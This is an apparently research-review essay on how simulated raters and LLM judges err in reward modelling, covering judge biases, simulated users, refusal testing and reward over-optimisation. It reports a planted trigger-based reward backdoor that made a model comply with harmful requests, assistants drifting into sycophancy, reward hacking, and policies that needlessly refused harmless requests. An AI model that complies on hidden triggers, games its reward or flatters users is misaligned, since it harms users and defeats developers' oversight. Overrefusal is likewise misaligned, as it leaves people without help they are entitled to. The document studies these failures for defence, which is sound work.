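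A uniform shift like this is harmless where only the differences between scores count, as in the Bradley–Terry model and GRPO. It causes problems when it affects some kinds of response more than others, or when the developer sets a pass mark. People also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (0.68 against 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for ratings and for many raters). So design choices mattered most where the human standard was weakest, which includes judgements about harm.

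### Position, length and self-preference

Some errors depend on a response's form and have little to do with its content. The best known is *position bias*. Zheng and colleagues had model judges compare two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 did so 24% of the time. When GPT-4's verdict changed, it usually favored whichever answer came first. Judging every pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, corrects most of this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

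*Length bias* is harder to remove. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists and padded them by adding a reworded copy of every list item. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These are old models, and newer judges may well resist this kind of padding. But measuring a judge's agreement with people won't reveal a preference for longer answers that they share. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators and crowdworkers shared this preference.

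*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is hard to measure because a strong model may pick its own answer on merit. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate this bias from differences in answer quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others that scored within 0.25 points of them. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge made it with the answers in both orders. They then subtracted the rate at which the same judge chose an arbitrary target in both orders when neither answer was its own.

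Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear tendency. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74% of the comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Having the judge pick a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

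I'm not sure how much of this is self-preference in the strict sense. The baseline's target is an arbitrary one of two answers, so subtracting it corrects for the judge's inconsistency but not for a general preference that the judge's own answers happen to satisfy. For example, a judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would look self-preferring. "Equal quality" was also determined by two other models, though three human experts' groupings matched that classification on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. The distinction may not matter much for training, because if the policy and the judge come from the same model, either mechanism rewards the policy for staying close to the judge's habits.

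### PRISM-X: people and their simulated counterparts

The most direct way to check a simulated person is to compare it with the real one. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this for several hundred people. They built on PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people talked to language models, rated the replies, and described themselves and what they wanted from AI. Two years later, 530 of them from 52 countries came back to try four assistants without knowing which was which:

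- the small open model Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it;
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a version trained in a similar way that also learned a short code for each user;
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

Participants talked with all four assistants about four kinds of subject, including something controversial and their own emotional wellbeing, and then rated and ranked the assistants.

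The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the assistants. In a harder version, it held its own conversations with the assistants before ranking them.

The simulated ratings largely matched people's. People ranked the personalised fine-tuned model first, followed by the model trained on everyone's ratings, the original model and the prompted one. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations, and swapped only the top two when it read the real ones. Its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human results in both versions, but a high correlation is easier to get when comparing only four assistants.

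GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual verdicts. It picked the participant's favourite assistant 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from its own, compared with 25% for guessing. To find out how much better a simulation could do, Kirk and colleagues checked each participant's ranking against that participant's ratings in the same trial. The top choice matched 69% of the time. This is a useful ceiling because it doesn't require a simulation to be more consistent than the person, but it covers only judgements that someone made in one sitting. Consistency over several weeks could be lower.

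Position bias accounts for some of the gap. The researchers shuffled the assistants, so an unbiased rater would rank each position best about 25% of the time. People ranked each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the first assistant best in 34% of trials and the last in 15%. After its own conversations, it ranked the first best in 45% and the last in 7%. Because the order was random, this bias did not favour any particular assistant, and much of it averaged out over 1,855 trials. A simulation can therefore rank assistants correctly overall and still predict any one person's preferences poorly. It may be good enough for a developer choosing between finished models, but a developer tailoring an assistant to individuals would be training on labels that get the person's favourite wrong at least 60% of the time.

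#### Eager users and flattering assistants

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Real users hardly ever flattered the assistant or agreed with it excessively, averaging 1.2 for sycophancy, while the simulated users averaged 3.4. The simulated users wrote polished, wordy messages and tended to recite their profiles. They brought up remote work and universal basic income, but real users started almost all the discussion of subjects such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. If a simulated user avoids sensitive subjects, the developer has little evidence of how it would rate an assistant's handling of them.

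The assistants also scored 0.4 points higher for sycophancy with simulated users than with real ones. But sycophancy built up only in conversations with real users, where if either side became more sycophantic, the other tended to follow in its next message. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply tended to be less so. A developer who tested only with these simulated users could miss the buildup that happens in real conversations.

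I am most troubled that the real participants tended to reward both sycophancy and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional bond). With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.3 more points on the 100-point preference rating, compared with 4.9 for being specific. The two models fine-tuned on human ratings, with no simulated rater involved, scored half a point higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for relationship-seeking than the models without that training. People and simulated users favoured sycophantic assistants to about the same degree, so the simulation was accurate on this trait, and training on it would reward flattery too.

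All the trait scores come from GPT-5.4. Repeated runs gave very similar scores, which shows that the model is consistent but not that people would score the messages as it did. The experiment also used a simple persona prompt with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues say more advanced simulators may do better.

### Simulated customers on τ-bench

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows similar problems in customer service across a much wider range of models. The study used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while another language model plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in the test's 165 tasks, about three per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

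They combined the comparison into an index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six parts. Four of them describe behaviour: the customer's style, how much information each message contains, how the customer asks for or signals a need for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings they give afterwards. For each measure of behaviour, the score is

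$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100,$$

where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%, which gives a score of about 48.

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulators were too cooperative: they volunteered details that a person would leave out, and when the agent caused problems they often suggested another approach, whereas a real customer would complain. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 64% of tasks with real customers and up to 78% with simulated ones.

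UserLM-8b, the model that Naous and colleagues trained to write like real users, scored only 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores of such specialised models to trouble following complicated role-play instructions. Success at staying in character in ordinary chat evidently didn't carry over to this task. Asking for more human behaviour didn't solve the problem either. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

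#### Inflated ratings

Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1's ratings. It scored the agent higher than the customers did, by 55% of the length of the scale on human-likeness and 18% on the overall score. It also gave much higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who looked only at task completion would conclude that the rater was a little harsh.

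Uniformly high ratings can still cause problems in GRPO, because it divides by the spread of the scores. Four responses rated 4.8, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.0 receive the same advantages as four rated 4, 6, 6 and 8. If the rater rates everything highly, differences that are mostly noise can affect the policy as much as real differences in quality.

τ-bench's own reward avoids raters altogether by checking whether the final database matches the expected one, and it disagreed with people as well. Customers considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and considered it failed or only partly done in 33% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses what users care about, and some of τ-bench's tasks do have known faults. But the customers may also have been wrong. Someone who hears that their flight is changed will probably report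 success, whether or not the agent changed the right booking. Some of those 71% could be apparent compliance that won a person's approval.

The study has limits as a standard of human behaviour. Its participants were paid to act out someone else's problem, mostly came from one English-speaking population, and dealt with a single agent. A real customer with a missing refund might be much less patient.

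### When the human labels are unstable

All of these checks treat people's verdicts as the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these verdicts may not express preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot based on the wording. One PRISM participant, who had to give a number, rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The participant probably had no view about greetings.

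Harm ratings were unstable too. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. A simulated rater can't match both of a person's conflicting ratings, so lower agreement on such prompts doesn't necessarily mean the simulated rater is worse.

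More attention or larger samples would not necessarily fix this instability, because the less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A rater trained on everyone's labels could therefore be more permissive than one trained only on labels from the consistent annotators.

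Consistent annotators may not be right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who rates near the top of the scale has less room to vary, which alone could produce part of this pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the inconsistent annotators leads to a better reward model. Repeating questions also doesn't catch people who consistently interpret a question differently than the developer intended, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

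I think the objection limits the use of a human standard but doesn't rule it out. Many comparisons involve an obvious difference in quality, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's preferences in those cases are probably stable. People's general wishes also seem steadier than their individual ratings. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half edited the text when given the chance.

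For requests near the boundary of harm, a developer could ask the same people for their verdicts more than once, some time apart and in different words, and let them say that they don't know. Verdicts that stay the same can be used to test the simulated rater. Where people are unsure or change their verdicts, the developer has no settled human answer to copy. The simulated rater will still label every pair, and the policy will learn from those labels, so the developer must decide openly how the assistant should respond.

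## Testing how the rater treats requests that should be refused

A developer who has decided which requests an assistant should refuse can check, before training, whether a simulated rater would reward those refusals. The check needs some requests that people want answered and some that they want refused. For each request, the developer prepares one response that complies and one that refuses, has the rater score both, and then averages the scores for each of the four combinations of request type and response type.

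### The four-cell test

Here are invented results for a rater that scores responses from 1 to 10.

| | Response complies | Response refuses |
|---|---|---|
| People want the request answered | 8 | 2 |
| People want the request refused | 8 | 2 |

The top row shows what the developer wants. In the bottom row, the refusal should score higher, but this rater scores compliance higher whatever the request. A judge might do this if it is prompted to assess only helpfulness.

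Suppose 5% of requests belong in the bottom row. The policy that people endorse complies with the other 95% and refuses these, so its average score is

$$0.95\times 8+0.05\times 2=7.7.$$

A policy that always complies averages 8.0. The reward favours harmful compliance by only 0.3 points, and a developer who saw the average rise from 7.7 to 8.0 during training could easily attribute the rise to better answers, since raising the score of ordinary answers from 8 to about 8.3 would have the same effect. Raw agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because this rater would match people 95% of the time, as would the hypothetical judge that accepts everything.

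Training can push strongly towards harmful compliance even though the average differs little, because it compares responses to the same request, and compliance leads by the full six points on every request in the bottom row. With $\beta=1$, that lead would in the ideal case turn a model that refuses such a request 95% of the time into one that complies about 95% of the time. A real run might take a while to get there because these requests are rare, but each one pushes the model towards compliance.

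A cell's average can also hide problems. A rater that gives 1 for help with a bomb and 9 for help with a scam averages 5 across the two. Counting how often the refusal gets the higher score for each type of harm can reveal such differences.

### Filling the cells

Public test sets cover both rows. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, takes some of its prompts from XSTest. It gives a question about killing an enemy in a video game as an example of a safe prompt. It keeps safe and unsafe prompts in separate subsets, so it is easy to report a score for each row.

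A score that combines requests that should be refused with requests that should be answered can mislead. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 740 safety prompts, each with one response that complies and one that refuses. Refusing is the right choice for 490 of the prompts, and complying is right for the other 250. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore score 66%, and one that always preferred compliance would score 34%. Neither can tell the two kinds of request apart, and their scores differ only because more of the prompts should be refused.

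The developer also has to check that responses in the "complies" column actually comply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used WildGuard, a response classifier, to label refusal and harm separately. WildGuard labelled only 62% of the non-refusing responses to unsafe prompts as harmful when no special cue was added. The rest might have been vague, off-topic or safely informative. If a developer counts every non-refusal as harmful compliance, a rater that correctly gives the harmless ones a high score will look worse than it is.

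### Raters that prefer compliance

A reward model trained on real users' reactions can learn to penalize correct refusals. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on how people in the WildChat conversations reacted to each answer, counting complaints against the answer and signs of satisfaction in its favor. Some users complained when the assistant had rightly refused a request, so the researchers used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to find unjustified complaints and correct the labels. It corrected about 572 out of 186,000, or 0.3%.

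These few labels had a very large effect. The table shows how often the smaller reward model preferred the right response on RM-Bench.

| | Harmful prompts (refusal is right) | Harmless prompts (answer is right) |
|---|---|---|
| With the corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model usually preferred harmful compliance, but with them it preferred a refusal for more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. So few labels may have had this effect because the data contained few other examples of refusals to sensitive requests. The exact figures may not be robust, though, since the 90.4% fell to 68.3% when Peng and colleagues kept the corrections but left out a separate step for detecting implicit praise.

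In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) planted a flaw in the reward to see what a model would learn from it. An LLM judge rewarded compliant, thorough answers to harmful requests that carried a trigger. The researchers penalised compliance with the same requests when the trigger was absent. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, with this reward. In 60 steps, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on triggered requests not seen in training, but barely rose on requests without the trigger.

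A four-cell test using only plain requests would not have revealed the problem with this reward, because it favoured refusals of those requests. To find the problem, the developer would have had to repeat the test with requests in other forms.

Khursheed and colleagues also gave some copies of the model *character training* first, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution, in this case one that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. The training used documents about the constitution, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked whether the model followed it. After 60 steps on the flawed reward, these copies gave harmful answers to 60% of the triggered requests, and by 120 steps they did so about as often as the original model. When the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts,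 it gave harmful answers to 65% of the triggered requests at 120 steps.

Character training therefore slowed the change without preventing it. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because a copy trained without that rule learned at about the same rate. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning contained an argument that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the model without character training. Reminding the character-trained models of the constitution did not bring the refusals back.

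Khursheed and colleagues call their setup very contrived. Half of each training batch contained the trigger, and they tested a single model with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong reward can quickly override earlier safety training, but it doesn't estimate how often developers' judges have such a flaw by accident.

### Judges that are easier on refusals than users are

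LLM judges can also give refusals more credit than users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. A classifier with about 88% accuracy sorted the responses by type. *Ethical refusals* give a reason such as harm or illegality, while *technical refusals* cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

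| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: win rate | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusals: win rate | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals: win rate | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Effect of an ethical refusal, in points | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Effect of a technical refusal, in points | −20 | −20 | −29 |

The win rates exaggerate the gap, because users declared far more ties than the judges did and so gave every kind of response fewer wins. The last two rows are a better comparison because they give the change in win rate associated with a refusal, holding constant the response's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of response it competed against. Both judges still penalized ethical refusals, but GPT-4o's penalty was 20 points smaller than users' and Llama's was nine points smaller.

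Pasch reports no such leniency towards technical refusals. GPT-4o treated them the same as users did, and Llama was nine points harsher. So the judges aren't lenient towards refusals in general. Pasch suspects that their own safety training makes them favour refusals that mention harm, but his data can't establish the cause.

The comparison also mixes the two rows of the four-cell test. The classifier labels a refusal by the reason given in the response, so refusing to explain how to kill a video-game enemy can count as an ethical refusal, just like refusing to explain how to kill a neighbour. The figures don't show whether GPT-4o rightly gave more credit to refusals of harmful requests or gave too much credit to needless refusals of harmless ones.

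#### Whether users' votes are the right standard

Pasch does not say who is right. There is some reason to doubt users' votes here, since they are voting on refusals of their own requests.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether people approve of refusals when the user means harm. They gave 480 participants requests and a motive for making them. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to put in a light-hearted book or to rework into something offensive. Participants then rated responses ranging from a flat refusal to full compliance. Across 3,840 ratings, they preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings.

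This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the participants were acting out a motive and the researchers had chosen requests that look neutral when no motive is given. People might judge an assistant differently if it had helped with a serious crime. Still, the evidence suggests that a user's approval is a poor guide to whether the assistant should have complied.

Users' votes are more useful in the top row, where a vote against the refusal of a harmless question is direct evidence that the refusal was needless. In the bottom row, the person the response could hurt has no vote, so the developer needs verdicts from people other than the requester. A judge whose ratings differ from users' votes there may be closer to what people would endorse.

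Zheng and colleagues also show that two columns can be too few. The best-liked alternative to full compliance was *partial compliance*, which gives general information without details the user could act on. It more than halved negative perceptions compared with a flat refusal, but the six reward models in the study undervalued it. A developer could add a third column for partial compliance.

The partial answers they tested, however, look cooperative but are deliberately vague and contain no open refusal. Some participants may have liked them because they didn't notice that anything was being refused. That would make these answers a form of apparent compliance, and a user who found out might have preferred an assistant that openly said what it was leaving out.

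### Correcting both errors with rules

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to correct reward models that favored either too much refusal or too much compliance. They started with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests, and used it to score responses to requests that the assistant should refuse. Its scores did not separate ideal refusals from badly worded ones, or either of these from responses with the forbidden content.

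The researchers first wrote a policy that set out which requests to refuse and how. They then broke it down into *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it carries out at least part of the request. An LLM judge answers yes or no for each proposition, and the probability of "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$. (The researchers also combined some of these probabilities into broader classes such as "ideal".) The total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

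$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the original reward model's score and each $w_i$ is the weight of one of these numbers.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The policy determined their order. For each pair with a better response $y_a$ and a worse one $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

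$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

This loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the original reward model gives 3 to a harmful answer and 2 to an ideal refusal, the rules must add at least two more points to the refusal than to the answer for the loss to reach zero.

The method needed few human labels. The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to tune the judge's prompts. But the method needed a capable judge. The smallest model they tried classified about 44% of the propositions correctly, and the largest about 94%. Before any reinforcement learning, they also checked how often the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one. The rules greatly reduced these errors, both for requests the model should answer and for requests it should refuse.

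#### Scores for safety and needless refusals

The researchers then trained three policies and evaluated the responses by hand. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a low value in either column lowers it. All figures are percentages.

| Reward used in training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
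| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but the F1 score weights the two columns equally, which is a value judgment. That weighting is why the helpfulness-only policy scores higher than the one with human safety labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found no unsafe content in 69% of the helpfulness-only policy's responses, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human safety labels. A developer who thinks one harmful answer is worse than several needless refusals might reasonably choose the human labels.

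Rules also helped with overcautious reward models. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16%. Adding them to another reward model, trained on outdated safety labels, reduced needless refusals by 10% and made the policy safer.

Mu and colleagues traced some of this caution to the human data, which contained too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests for the reward model to learn that such refusals were bad. The first policy they trained on this data had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set.

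*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a more recent method that uses a separate rater to detect refusals of harmless prompts. On these prompts, the reward averages the scores of a general reward model, which favours helpful answers, and GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the response is a refusal. The refusal check discourages the policy from refusing.

#### When the rule itself is wrong

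Explicit rules make a label easy to trace, but they can still misclassify a request. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B record facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules then turned these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Anyone with the recorded facts can work out why one response ranked above another.

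Under one rule, a refusal is justified whenever the topic is sensitive and the user asks how to do something. Privacy is listed as a sensitive topic, so the rule could cover a question about how to protect one's own data. After DPO on 465 pairs labelled this way, the policy refused 85% of 655 toxic prompts, but it also refused 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, perhaps partly because the rule is so broad.

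Lyu and Rahmani also checked the recorded facts on 200 prompts. The labelling model produced unusable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Every failure therefore removed a case from the bottom row, which the overall failure rate of 4% doesn't show. Developers should count missing scores separately for each cell.

### How well judges recognise harm

A rater must be able to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones to score the bottom row correctly. In some checks, models agreed closely with people. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a person labelled 250 responses that GPT-5-mini had classified as harmful and 250 that it had classified as clean, and agreed with it on 90.6% (kappa 0.81). In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a Meta model built to detect unsafe content, matched the consensus of two human raters on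 94.8% of 97 responses (kappa 0.90). ShieldGemma-9B did less well in the same comparison, with a kappa of 0.74, and missed ten responses that the raters considered compliant.

High agreement in a balanced sample doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 responses and calls 950 clean and 50 harmful. People then find that 96% of the "clean" ones really are clean and 84% of the "harmful" ones really are harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of each label, agreement would be 90%. But among all 1,000 responses, the judge caught 42 harmful ones and missed 38, so its false acceptance rate is nearly 48%. (These numbers are invented.)

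Judges do much worse on unfamiliar responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected responses from four open models to 100 harmful requests. Some requests were plain, and others came from automated attacks that are designed to get past a model's refusals and can produce strange or garbled text. People rated more than 6,600 responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and those rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

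The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialised judges, including Llama Guard 3. The judges' overall accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%. Guessing would give 50% in the main comparison, where half the responses were harmful. Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't solve the problem, because the judges' scores barely separated the two groups.

These figures cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only those to save effort. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge should get right, and left many responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. It also removed any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed. The study is therefore much better evidence about false alarms than about harmful responses that a judge misses, which is the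 error that would let a policy earn rewards for harmful compliance.

The human labellers marked a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A judge that looked for usable harmful information could reasonably disagree with some of these labels. This probably explains only part of the gap, but a developer should make sure the judge and the human labellers use the same definition of harm.

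Averaging the scores of several judges did not produce a clear match with the human ratings. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The researchers also measured how accurate a judge was on difficult responses that the other three all judged wrongly. If the judges made independent mistakes, its accuracy would be the same on these responses as on any others, but one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's fell from 51% to 23%. Judges on a panel can therefore make the same mistakes, so people still need to read some of the responses on which the whole panel agrees.

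## How training enlarges the rater's errors

A check before training measures a rater's errors on the responses the policy writes at that point. Training then makes highly scored responses more common, including those the rater scores too highly. The rater can therefore be wrong about a growing share of the policy's responses even if the rater never changes.

To see why, split the simulated score into two parts:

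$$r_{\text{sim}}(x,y)=r_{\text{human}}(x,y)+e(x,y).$$

Here $r_{\text{human}}$ is the score people would give, and $e$ is the rater's error, positive when it overrates a response and negative when it underrates one. Training uses only their sum, so an extra point of error counts as much as an extra point of $r_{\text{human}}$. The highest-scoring responses therefore tend to be both better and more overrated than average.

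Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. If the human score and the error vary independently and both follow bell curves, the share of a gain in simulated score that people would also recognise is, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{human}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{human}})+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If the human score has twice the variance of the rater's error, the human score rises two thirds as much as the simulated score and never falls. It would fall only if the policy produced responses that the simulated rater scores highly and people dislike.

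### A bad kind of response that starts at 2%

Suppose the rater gives its highest score to a kind of response that people reject, such as confident medical advice with an invented source, and 2% of a policy's responses are of this kind. The rater scores all the other responses equally, and so do people.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, a bad response wins whenever there is at least one among them. Each response has a 98% chance of being fine, so the chance that a bad one wins is

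$$1-0.98^n.$$

With 16 responses, $0.98^{16}$ is about 0.724, so the developer ends up with a bad response 27.6% of the time. With 64, $0.98^{64}$ is about 0.274, so this rises to 72.6%. The size of the rater's error makes no difference here, because the highest-scoring response is chosen whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

Under a KL penalty, the size does matter, because the ideal policy reweights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the bad kind leads by one point, its share becomes

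$$\frac{0.02\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.02\,e^{1/\beta}+0.98}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is $e^2\approx 7.39$, and the bad kind's share of responses is $0.148/(0.148+0.98)$, or 13%. With $\beta=0.2$, the multiplier is $e^5\approx 148$, and the share is $2.97/(2.97+0.98)$, or 75%. If people would score ordinary responses 0 and the bad kind −1, training with $\beta=0.2$ raises the average simulated score from 0.02 to 0.75 and lowers the average human score from −0.02 to −0.75.

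Only 2% of responses are bad at the start, so a check on random pairs gives little warning, because just $2\times0.02\times0.98$, or 3.9%, of pairs contain exactly one bad response. The KL divergence also gives little warning, because it measures the overall change in the policy. Raising the share of bad responses from 2% to 75% adds about 2.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while Gao and colleagues pushed best-of-$n$ sampling to about 10 nats.

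Real runs approach the ideal policy gradually, if they reach it at all. In GRPO with groups of eight, about 15% of groups would contain a bad response at the start. If a group contains exactly one, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. These advantages don't depend on the size of the rater's error, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Each such update makes bad responses a little more common, so more of the later groups contain them.

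### Over-optimisation as a measured effect

To avoid paying for human labels at every step, Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Dubois and colleagues later found the same pattern with real human labels in AlpacaFarm.

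If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The number $a$ measures the early gain, and $b$ measures how quickly errors cancel it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so a developer could optimise against them further before the gold score fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

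Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, a reward model can learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those pairs, past the point where extra length improves them. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

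Later work has filled in how much the number of labels matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further drift from the starting policy brings no more real gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra labels raise that limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

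The formula fitted the results closely, but for the smallest reward model a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed starting policy rather than training a new one. Simulated raters add another problem, because more labels only bring the reward model closer to the rater's own judgments. A million labels from a judge that rewards flattery would produce a reward model that reproduces that preference very accurately.

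*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail altogether when the rater's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A policy can then get a very high average score from a few vastly overrated responses, while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its responses are no better than before. A reward with an upper limit, such as a judge's score from 1 to 10, prevents this failure. The limit doesn't help in the 2% example, where the bad kind of response needs a lead of only one point.

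#### Random and systematic errors

The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could compute the right answers, so the researchers could add errors to the reward and still measure the models' true accuracy. Moderate rates of random error slowed training but made little difference to final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid that format.

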